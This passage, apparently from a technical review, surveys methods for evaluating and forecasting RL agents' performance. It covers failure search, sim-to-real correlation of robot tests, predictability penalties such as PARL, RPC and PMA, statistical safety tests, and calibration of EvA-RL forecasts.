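Evaluators can also look for states where the agent is likely to fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict failures from the start state, using data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many start states, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. On a simulated driving task, finding a crash took a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 using random start states. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, finding a failure took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000.

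A plain average over these difficult cases would greatly overstate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling over start states instead of actions. If start state $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$ in deployment and $q(x)$ in testing, they weight each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$. They show that the variance of the estimate is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from $x$.

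Suppose 1% of journeys start on ice, where the car crashes once in 100 runs, and the rest start on dry roads, where it crashes once in 10,000. The best plan then puts about 9% of the tests on ice. Counting each crash on ice as 0.11 of a crash and each crash on a dry road as 1.09 keeps the estimated crash rate correct on average. A poor failure predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as testing covers every state where the agent can fail.

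EvA-RL's evaluator doesn't need these weights, because it can learn directly how results from hard start states relate to deployment returns. But it shares a weakness with the search by Uesato and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method isn't sufficient if the final agent fails in different ways from the earlier agents.

All these approaches require putting the agent into the chosen state. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that only a simulator allows a direct reset to any state, though a person can sometimes move a robot by hand. It would be dangerous, for example, to start a real car at 100 km/h in a closing gap between two lorries. Assessments from such states will usually run in a simulator, so the forecast also depends on how closely simulated behaviour matches real behaviour.

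### How well simulated robot tests predict real ones

Robotics researchers have measured this by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots. Most report the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

In an early study, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room, built a virtual copy, and compared nine navigation agents in both. The correlation between real and simulated success was only 0.18, mainly because agents had learned to slide along the simulated walls when they hit them, taking shortcuts that a real robot could not. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844, but Kadian and colleagues chose the settings to maximise it, so the figure may be too high for other agents.

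Later studies used simulations built to match a particular robot and workspace. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation between simulated and real results of −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 for simulations of the actual tasks.

Li and colleagues developed SIMPLER, a set of simulations for two common robot arms. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, matched the objects' colours and textures, and tuned the simulated arms to follow recorded movements of the real ones. For six policies on three groups of tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.924. To measure how serious the ranking mistakes were, they found the largest real difference in success rate between each policy and any other it was misranked against in simulation. These differences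 averaged 5.6 percentage points.

Six policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.92 from six points is compatible with a true value from about 0.43 to 0.99. Three of the six were also the same model at different stages of training, including the beginning, and it is easy to rank an untrained policy below a trained one.

Simulation predicted real performance less well for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.402 for SIMPLER and higher for two other simulators, VLA-Arena (0.725) and REALM (0.785). SIMPLER's correlation was 0.701 when the researchers changed the lighting or camera image, but only 0.086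 when they reworded the instructions. With only five policies, part of the drop from 0.924 could be chance. *AutoEval* (2025) also found that an automated system using real robots agreed better with human-run trials than SIMPLER did.

Some of the highest correlations come from simulators that generate video. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each action. Eight policies then acted in the generated video for 30 seconds at a time, starting from real first frames. A vision-language model scored each run from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 runs, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials. The correlation improved with the number of trials, which supports testing a policy in many different situations.

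A simulated score can correlate highly with real performance and still be a poor forecast of it. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. It compared only three policies on each task, so even those correlations are weak evidence. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a video simulator for Google's Gemini Robotics policies also underestimated real success, despite a correlation of 0.86. An evaluator trained on real returns could learn to correct a constant gap like this, but the gap would mislead anyone who read the simulated score as a success rate.

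Badithela and colleagues remove the bias with a small number of real trials. Their method, SureSim, runs $n$ trials both in reality and in simulation, and $N$ more in simulation only. With real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $F_i$, the estimate of average real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N} \sum_{i=1}^{n+N} F_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - F_i).$$

If the simulated scores average 0.70, and real scores average 0.05 lower in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.65. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples.

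For one policy tested on many household objects, the correlation between paired scores was 0.72. With 60 real trials alone, the 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulated trials with SureSim reduced the width to 0.16. This took about a quarter less robot time than reaching the same precision with real trials alone. For the policy that put objects into a box, SureSim saved about a fifth of the robot time when the tests included all four positions, but none when they left out the hard one.

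The simulated trials help only if $Y_i - F_i$ varies less than $Y_i$. Even with unlimited simulation, the correlation between simulated and real scores must exceed $\sigma_F / (2\sigma_Y)$, where $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_Y$ are their respective standard deviations. If these are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

SureSim's correlations compare different situations for one policy, while the other studies mostly compare average scores across policies. A simulator can rank policies correctly without predicting where any of them will fail. EvA-RL needs both kinds of accuracy, because it must forecast a separate value for each start state as the policy changes. The robot studies also simulate whole tasks, so they don't test whether a few steps can predict the outcome of a long run. Deshmukh and colleagues combine short runs with changed dynamics only in a small navigation task.

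None of these studies trained a policy to make its simulated results more informative about its real performance. They measure how well simulation predicts the performance of ordinary policies, so they don't show whether penalizing forecasting error would improve those predictions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports the closest experiment, in which briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised the average correlation between their simulated scores and the real results from 0.785 to 0.878. The fine-tuning taught the policies to do the tasks in the simulator and did not reward predictability. Too much fine-tuning can make a policy repeat fixed movements, which hides how it would cope with unfamiliar situations.

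## Training agents to follow predictable trajectories

Before EvA-RL, researchers had trained agents to make their next states or actions easier to predict, so that a pedestrian, for example, can tell where a delivery robot will be in two seconds. In EvA-RL, Deshmukh and colleagues instead penalise errors in forecasting the return, whatever trajectory the agent follows to earn it.

### The entropy rate of a trajectory

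The most direct of these methods is Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), from *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023). It measures unpredictability by entropy. A random outcome with probabilities $p_i$ has entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The entropy rate of a policy is the entropy $H$ of its whole sequence of states, divided by the number of steps, as runs become very long:

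$$\bar h^\pi = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, H(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T).$$

PARL trains the policy to maximise its expected return minus $k \bar h^\pi$, where the coefficient $k$ sets the price of unpredictability.

Because of the Markov property, the entropy rate equals the long-run average of a local entropy, which is the entropy of the next state given the current one. Training could treat this local entropy as a penalty at each step, except that it depends on the policy's own action probabilities. Standard algorithms need a penalty that depends only on the state and the action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a surrogate,

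$$c(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \log P(s' \mid s,a),$$

which is the entropy of the next state once the action is known.

Suppose a car chooses to turn left or right at a junction with equal probability, and on 10% of attempts it slips onto the other road. It is equally likely to end up on either road, so the local entropy is 1 bit. Given the chosen action, the outcome is split 90/10, so the surrogate entropy is only 0.47 bits. The surrogate leaves out the other 0.53 bits, which come from the policy's random choice between the two turns.

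### Why a deterministic policy is enough

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some policy with the lowest possible entropy rate is deterministic, and that minimising the surrogate can find it even though the surrogate leaves that part out. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and has three steps.

First, minimising the average surrogate is an ordinary decision problem with a fixed cost for each state and action. In such a problem a random choice between actions can't do better than the best of them, so some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal. Second, mixing several distributions gives an entropy at least as high as the average of their separate entropies, so no policy's surrogate rate $\bar c^\pi$ exceeds its true rate $\bar h^\pi$. Third, a deterministic policy mixes nothing, so its two rates are equal. For every policy $\pi$, it follows that

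$$\bar h^{\hat\pi} = \bar c^{\hat\pi} \le \bar c^{\pi} \le \bar h^{\pi}.$$

The theorem covers only deterministic minimisers of the surrogate. If the car never slips, the surrogate is zero for every policy, including one that turns at random at every junction. An engineer who wants a predictable car must then remove the randomness in its actions, for instance by always using the mean of the action distribution. The theorem also concerns entropy alone, and doesn't show that the best compromise between entropy and return is deterministic.

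### What PARL measures in practice

PARL has to learn the transition probabilities. In continuous tasks, it trains a network $f$ to predict the next state $s'$ and assumes the prediction errors follow a normal distribution. The entropy of that distribution depends on the logarithm of its variance, so the reported entropy rate is the log of the squared error, $\log (f(s,a) - s')^2$, averaged over a run. This rate can be negative, and a fall of 1 means the typical squared error has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7.

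This measure mixes randomness with the difficulty of modelling. Park and Levine (2023) point out in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* that the simulated four-legged robot Ant is deterministic but very hard to model because it makes frequent contact with the ground. Even networks with layers of 2,048 units made errors that smaller ones made. In such a simulator the exact surrogate is the same for every policy, so any effect of PARL must come from steering the robot towards movements that the network can predict more easily.

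DDPG trains a deterministic policy, so in a deterministic simulator only the starting position is random. Even so, in the PARL paper's experiments it had the highest measured entropy rate of the methods tested on Ant (4.14) and HalfCheetah (3.84). A version of PARL built on SAC, another standard algorithm, was more predictable on HalfCheetah, with an entropy rate of −0.02 and about the same return as DDPG, roughly 11,000.

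### The cost in return

The main robot experiments added PARL's penalty to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained ten agents per setting and tested each agent on 50 runs. The table gives average returns and, in brackets, entropy rates for agents acting deterministically.

| $k$ | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,014 (0.52) | 5,192 (0.82) |
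| 0.05 | 3,414 (−0.16) | 3,185 (0.27) | 5,116 (0.27) |
| 0.1 | 2,279 (−0.20) | 2,634 (−0.41) | 5,342 (0.11) |
| 0.25 | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,612 (−4.77) | 5,687 (−0.37) |
| 0.5 | 1,212 (−1.98) | 1,218 (−6.44) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

The returns have standard deviations of about 1,000 to 1,700, so the small gains at $k = 0.05$ may be due to chance. The losses at $k = 0.5$ are much larger on Walker and Ant, where return fell by about 60%, but Ant's typical squared prediction error also fell about a thousandfold.

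Part of that improvement probably came from the agent hardly moving. Ant normally earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, and at $k = 0.5$ its runs lasted 986 steps on average, so survival would account for most of its 1,218 points. Planning methods can have the same problem. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a maze in which an agent rewarded for predictable actions might stay in one place forever, because an observer can easily guess its next action there. The agent needed a small negative reward to reach the goal.

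On a simulated motorway, PARL's agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With $k = 1$, the average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05 and the return per step from about 0.77 to 0.71. But runs lasted 29.6 steps instead of 24.4, so the return over a whole run rose from 18.9 to 20.9. On a roundabout, the agents drove through at a constant high speed. Most of the unpredictability was in the roundabout itself, and a fast car spends less time there. A predictability penalty therefore may not produce cautious driving.

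Two grid tasks included randomness. In the first, a slippery stretch of floor spun the robot in a random direction with probability 0.35. PPO agents crossed it, while PARL agents consistently took the dry path around it. In the second, the robot could give up a small amount of reward to switch off moving obstacles, and PARL agents learned to do so.

### Paying for information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, had earlier obtained similar driving behaviour by charging the agent for the information it uses. Their method, RPC, has an encoder that turns each state into a short code $z$, and the policy acts only on this code. A second network, $m$, predicts the next code from the current code and action. With $\phi$ for the encoder's probabilities, the agent pays a price $\lambda$ per bit for

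$$\log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

An observation that matches the prediction adds nothing new, so it needs almost no bits. The agent can therefore use fewer bits by learning to predict better or by avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In simulated traffic, agents with a tight limit on information overtook less and kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front. They needed more bits per observation when they were within 15 metres of another car.

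At 0.3 bits per observation, RPC had a return of 3,562 on a walking task, compared with 1,978 for the best alternative form of compression. Eysenbach and colleagues also bound how much return the agent would lose by acting on predicted codes instead of observations. The loss is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is the information used over a run. But with a discount factor of 0.99, 0.3 bits per step adds up to a $C$ of about 30 bits, which makes the bound several times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore useful only for policies that use very little information from their observations. Eysenbach and colleagues name lower reward on the training tasks as the method's main limitation, and think it is probably unavoidable.

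A successor, *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025), penalises unpredictable actions instead. It adds to each reward a small multiple $\alpha$ of $\log q(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1})$, where $q$ is a network that predicts the action from the codes before and after it and from the previous action. Over 20 training runs per task, the method's average score was higher than SAC's on all six walking and balancing tasks, and by a wide margin on some, such as 479 against 317 for a walking humanoid and 920 against 683 for a standing one-legged robot. RPC scored below SAC on five of the six. When the robots were made 50% heavier, the new method kept 80% of its score and SAC kept 73%.

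It is less clear that the penalty caused these gains. You et al. set $\alpha$ to 0.00001 on five tasks and 0.0001 on the sixth, Walker Walk. In a separate test on Walker Walk, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 made the recorded trajectories only 2% more compressible, and halving their size required an $\alpha$ of 0.01. With such small penalties, the extra networks may have helped in some other way. The network $q$ also receives the state that follows the action, so it can infer an action without being able to predict it beforehand, just as someone who sees that a car has moved left can infer that it steered left.

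### Removing unpredictable actions

Park and Levine's Predictable MDP Abstraction (PMA) changes the actions available to the agent. The policy picks an abstract action, and a trained decoder turns it into motor commands. Before anyone specifies a task, training rewards the decoder for producing outcomes that are easy to predict, producing different outcomes for different abstract actions, and visiting parts of the environment that the model hasn't yet learned to predict. The last two rewards stop the decoder from mapping every action to standing still.

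A planner or learning algorithm can then solve a new task entirely inside the learned model, which yields a forecast of the return. This makes PMA more relevant to forecasting returns than PARL or RPC. In one test, Park and Levine trained policies on simulated runs of up to 200 steps and compared predicted returns with real returns. With ordinary models, the predicted returns were often far too high because the policies had learned to exploit the models' mistakes. With PMA, real returns generally fell only modestly short of the predictions. In the planning tests, PMA was the only method that succeeded on Ant.

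Their theory shows how accurate the model has to be. If its next-state distributions are off by an average of $\varepsilon$, the corresponding term in the bound on the return error is $2\gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R$ is the largest reward per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and an error of 1%, this term is 198, although no return can exceed 100. This is a worst-case bound, and the measured errors were far smaller relative to the returns, but accurate one-step predictions still don't guarantee an accurate forecast of a long run.

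PMA discards actions permanently, so it suits tasks that have a good, predictable solution. Park and Levine give the example of a car, which people can use for nearly all its purposes without modeling the many ways to break it. PMA might not be able to solve a task that requires entering unpredictable situations.

### Forecasting the actions of a finished agent

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) studied how well an observer can predict agents that were not trained to be predictable. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get them permanently stuck. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC has no such model, but it plays better with extra computing time, which suggests some internal planning. IMPALA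 shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the agent's next five actions. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. The network for MuZero was 40% accurate when given only the current state and action, and 87% accurate when also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most. If errors at the five steps were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per action. Thinker's plans improved accuracy by a similar amount, while the hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA improved it only moderately.

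Sokoban is deterministic, and in these tests the agents always took their highest-rated action, so chance explains little of the 60% failure rate without the plans. The predictor mostly lacked MuZero's calculation. An agent can be hard to predict simply because its calculations are hard to reproduce.

The second approach was to run the agent five steps ahead in a learned copy of the game. For DRC and IMPALA, this worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the copy was nearly perfect. Chung and colleagues then made the copies worse in three ways: they used a much smaller network, replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with no move, or showed the character slightly out of place. Action forecasts from simulation generally lost more accuracy than forecasts from plans. A plan made with a poor model still influences what the agent does, but an agent simulated in a poor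 model may encounter situations it has never seen and behave oddly.

They also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly marked tile within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the mark didn't affect reward, so training didn't push the agents to represent it. This could matter for safety, since an engineer may want warning of events that don't affect reward.

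Chung and colleagues left open whether DRC's activations contain plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. Linear classifiers could predict from the activations at each square whether the agent would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction. Altering these activations changed the agent's actions. The plan is organized by square rather than by time step, which may be why it was of limited help to a predictor that had to list the next five actions in order.

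### Predictable paths and predictable returns

A random path can have a predictable return. Suppose a patrol robot earns 1 point per step for 100 steps and chooses at random between two equally good corridors at every step. Its path has 100 bits of entropy, so no one could guess the route, but its return is always 100.

Suppose a delivery robot also earns 1 point per step and always takes the same route, which ends at a weak bridge. On 1% of runs the bridge collapses and the robot loses 10,000 points. The entropy of its path is only 0.08 bits, but its return is either 100 or −9,900. The average return is zero, with a standard deviation of about 995. An engineer who watches 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no collapse, and in that case would estimate the expected return at 100.

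Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it would be the same if the collapse reduced the return by only one point. PARL's penalty would hardly discourage the crossing, while the return-variance term in EvA-RL's training penalty would discourage it strongly.

Without any randomness, the return from a given start state is fixed, but a short run may still not reveal it. For example, the two cars that drove identically in town could both have been deterministic, even though one later stopped at the slip road.

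Someone deciding whether to deploy a fleet of delivery robots, or which of two software versions to install, needs a predictable return. The choice of corridor doesn't matter to them if every corridor is equally safe. People who share a corridor with a robot need to know where it will go next, as does an operator who may have to stop it. The average return over a year doesn't help the operator decide whether to stop the robot in the next five seconds. A forecast of its actions could help, though Chung and colleagues note that such forecasts risk false alarms.

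Low entropy may not make a robot predictable to the people around it. If a robot makes the same strange detour every day, a model trained on its past runs can predict the detour, but a visitor can't. Robotics researchers therefore often define predictability by what a person expects the robot to do, given its goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes estimating those expectations from human demonstrations, then giving more weight to movements that people let the robot finish without stepping in.

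A visitor who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the path. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) separates predictability, the probability of a path given the goal, from legibility, the probability of the goal given the path. The two can conflict. If a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, the straight path is the most predictable, but *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that it leaves the observer guessing which cup the arm will take. An early curve to one side is less efficient but makes the choice clear sooner.

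## From a forecast to a guarantee

Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how wrong the forecast of its return could be. The bound that Deshmukh and colleagues proved, $\sqrt{e(\pi)}$, is a starting point. It holds for the average forecast $\hat J$ because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares:

$$(J - \hat J)^2 = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\big] \Big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}\Big[ \big(V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\big)^2 \Big] = e(\pi).$$

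The errors recorded during training come from earlier versions of the policy, so an engineer would have to measure $e(\pi)$ for the finished one by running it from random deployment start states. With one run per start state, the measured error again includes the variance of the returns. The driving agent's rare collisions alone would make the interval extend about 20 points either way, even if every forecast were perfect. Two runs per start state would avoid this, but certifying the forecast would still require the long runs it was meant to replace.

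### What a handful of runs can certify

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives such an interval without a learned evaluator. It assumes that the $n$ runs are independent and that every return lies between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of error, the interval around the average return is

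$$\bar G \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The calculation is even simpler for runs that either succeed or fail. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate still plausible, at the 95% level, after $n$ runs without a failure.

| Runs | Hoeffding interval | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
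|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 0.61 | 45% |
| 25 | ± 0.27 | 11% |
| 100 | ± 0.14 | 3% |
| 1,000 | ± 0.04 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.014 | 0.03% |

After five runs, the Hoeffding interval is wider than the whole range of possible returns. If returns lie between −200 and 100, every interval is 300 times as wide as it would be for returns between 0 and 1, and even 1,000 runs leave an uncertainty of 13 points either way.

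These figures apply to full-length runs from randomly drawn deployment start states. EvA-RL's five assessment runs are short and start from fixed states, so they don't provide even these guarantees about deployment. The evaluator can still forecast far more precisely than the figures in the table because it uses the results of many earlier policies. But that precision depends on the new policy resembling the earlier ones, an assumption that Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require.

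Comparing two policies also takes many trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses a statistical test to compare two robot policies, with the null hypothesis that the new policy is no better. In one of its examples, the policies have success rates of 45% and 55%. By a standard calculation, an engineer would need about 300 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. An engineer who checks an ordinary test after every trial and stops at the first favourable result will approve too many policies that are no better, so stopping early requires a test designed for it.

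### Testing a candidate on held-out data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) combines training with a statistical safety test. The user picks a minimum acceptable return, such as that of the policy already in use, and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm outputs a policy below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. It estimates a new policy's return by applying importance sampling to logged runs of earlier policies.

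The algorithm sets aside four fifths of the runs as test data. It uses the remaining fifth to search for a candidate policy that has a high estimated return and is predicted to pass the test. It then uses the test data once, to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found".

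To predict whether a candidate will pass, the algorithm estimates what the lower bound would be with as many runs as the test set contains. In the version based on Student's t-test, the predicted bound is

$$\hat X - t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m} ,$$

where $\hat X$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the reweighted returns in the training data, $m$ is the number of test runs, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a constant, about 1.65 for a large test set and $\delta = 0.05$.

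Suppose the current policy has a return of 0.50 and there are 400 test runs. Candidate A has an estimated return of 0.70, but it behaves so differently from the old policies that its reweighted returns have a standard deviation of 3. Its predicted bound is 0.45, below the current policy's return, so it would probably fail. Candidate B has an estimated return of 0.60, but its reweighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.8 and its predicted bound is 0.53, so the algorithm picks B.

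Like EvA-RL, this method gives up some return for a policy that is easier to evaluate. If Thomas and colleagues' algorithm overestimates a candidate policy's performance during training, the candidate usually fails the test and the old policy stays in place. EvA-RL, however, has no separate test. The evaluator that guides training also produces the final forecast, so no independent check would reveal a mistake that the two networks share.

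The test data have to be separate because a search over many policies will find some that look good by luck. If two unacceptable policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be almost 10%. With 100 such policies and independent errors, it is 99.4%. If the test data are held back until a single candidate remains, the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes stays at 5%, however many policies the search considered.

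With few training runs, the search tends to find candidates that seem certain to pass but then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only mixtures of the original policy and a new one. If the new policy's share is one half, an action that had a probability of 0.4 under the original policy must keep a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the share by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest.

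### How strong the guarantee is

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the lower bound. The first is a concentration inequality, related to Hoeffding's, that caps very large reweighted returns. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. The second, a t-test, assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third, the bootstrap, estimates the distribution by resampling the data. The last two give tighter bounds, but their error rates can exceed $\delta$.

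In a test on artificial data with occasional very large values, the concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials, although the allowed rate was 5%. The bootstrap's error rate was close to 5%, and the t-test was too conservative with small samples. On Mountain Car, the concentration inequality needed 900 runs to find an improvement, or 400 with cross-validation. In a version that repeatedly collected new data, the bootstrap could find one with as few as 50 runs. That version wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never in a small grid task or an advertising task built from real company data.

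The t-test's lower bound is cautious for reweighted returns, which have rare large gains, but not for a driving agent's ordinary returns, which have rare large losses. If collisions happen on 1% of runs, 37% of 100-run tests will contain none. When returns otherwise vary little, the lower bound from those collision-free tests will be above the true average, so it will be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

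Repeating the procedure also adds risk. The original paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the probability of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the limit over ten rounds is 50%, and keeping it at 5% would require $\delta = 0.5\%$ in each round.

The repeated version in the experiments also kept its old test data. Those data had influenced which policies ran next, and therefore which candidates the algorithm later proposed, so they were not fully independent of those candidates. Thomas and colleagues considered the resulting bias small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. A stricter variant discards the test data after each approval.

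Several later methods use the same structure. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving agent that adopts a new policy only if its bootstrap lower bound exceeds the estimated return of the current policy. This comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the current policy's estimate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead calculates a lower bound on the difference between the two policies' returns, which accounts for the uncertainty in both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the approach to language models, using held-out data to calculate an upper bound on a measure of harm.

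Like EvA-RL's forecasts, all these guarantees assume that conditions in deployment match those in the data.

### Adapting the data instead of the policy

Sometimes the policy is fixed and the engineer can choose only how to collect data about it. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) showed that running a different policy and reweighting the results can give a more precise estimate than running the fixed policy itself.

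Suppose a policy earns 100 points on 1% of its runs and 1 point on the rest, so its expected return is 1.99. Most small samples contain no 100-point runs. If we instead collect data with a policy that produces them about half the time, we correct for the difference by weighting each 100-point run by about 0.02 and each 1-point run by about 2. With the right probabilities, every reweighted return is exactly 1.99, so a single run is enough to determine the expected return.

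In general, the ideal data-collecting policy makes each run $g(h)/J(\pi)$ times as likely as it is under the policy being evaluated. Hanna and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if the environment is deterministic and all returns are positive. Finding it directly would require knowing $J(\pi)$, the number they want to estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts with a copy of the policy being evaluated and gradually changes it, making the actions in each run more likely in proportion to the square of that run's reweighted return. Every run collected along the way still gives an unbiased estimate, so the final estimate can use all of them.

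In a small grid task, 100 runs of the final data-collecting policy gave a mean squared error 85% lower than 100 runs of a partly trained policy did. For a fully trained policy, whose returns varied less, the reduction was 31%. The method also helped on two simulated balancing tasks, though only slightly on one. It can't remove randomness that comes from the environment, and a badly chosen step size can make the estimate worse.

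For a driving agent, the rare runs with large returns are mostly collisions. An algorithm that makes such runs more common would deliberately cause more crashes, so it should be run in a simulator. Deshmukh and colleagues describe EvA-RL as the converse of this approach, because EvA-RL keeps the method of collecting assessment data fixed and changes the policy.

### Policies whose improvement will be detectable

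Recent work in statistics and economics trains policies specifically to pass a later significance test. This work mostly concerns single decisions, such as which message to send to a patient, so it avoids the long products of weights that make importance sampling noisy.

Optimising against a model's predictions favours options whose value the model overestimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) addresses this problem by considering both a policy's expected improvement and its expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its later estimate. The paper proves that beyond a certain point, any gain in expected improvement lowers the expected z-score.

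They tested the method on data from a trial that randomly assigned 680,000 pharmacy customers to one of 22 flu-vaccination reminders or to none. The model predicted that choosing the reminder with the best predicted result for each customer would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On held-out data, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Only about 4.5% of the test group had received the reminder that this policy would have chosen, so the estimate of its vaccination rate came from a small part of the data.

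The new method found a policy with a similar estimated increase, this time significant at the 95% level. For about half the customers, the policy chose randomly among several reminders, which made more of the test data usable for evaluating it. A more cautious policy had half the estimated increase, but the result was significant at the 99% level. The held-out test was still necessary because the model had greatly overestimated the benefits of these policies too.

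*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids splitting the data by calculating lower bounds that hold for every policy on a list at once, with 95% probability, and choosing the policy with the highest bound. The chosen policy's bound therefore holds with 95% probability too. The margin between estimate and bound has to widen as the list grows, from about 1.6 standard errors for one policy to about 3.3 for 100 policies with independent errors. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to decide how many candidate answers a language model should generate before picking one. It keeps the default of one answer unless a larger number has a positive lower bound on its improvement.

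Finding a policy that provably improves on the current one can take much less data than finding the best policy. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) explains that finding the best policy requires choosing the right treatment even for people whom it barely affects, and detecting such small effects takes many observations. A policy that only has to improve on the current one can leave those people's treatment unchanged.

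### Calibrating forecasts on earlier policies

Conformal prediction can use EvA-RL's forecast errors for earlier policies to put a margin around its forecast for the final one, but it requires all of these errors, including the final policy's, to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Suppose an engineer saves 19 policies from a training run, measures their returns in deployment, and finds that no forecast was off by more than 6 points. If the errors are exchangeable, the final policy's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it would be the largest only 5% of the time. A margin of 6 points would then be right at least 95% of the time.

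The final policy doesn't meet this condition. The evaluator has trained on results from earlier policies, so its errors on them may be unusually small. Training also used the evaluator's forecasts to shape the final policy, and may have moved it towards behaviour that none of the earlier policies showed. The evaluator's error on the final policy could therefore be larger than its errors on the earlier ones. It could also be smaller, because the penalty is meant to reduce it, and the earlier errors aren't enough to tell which.

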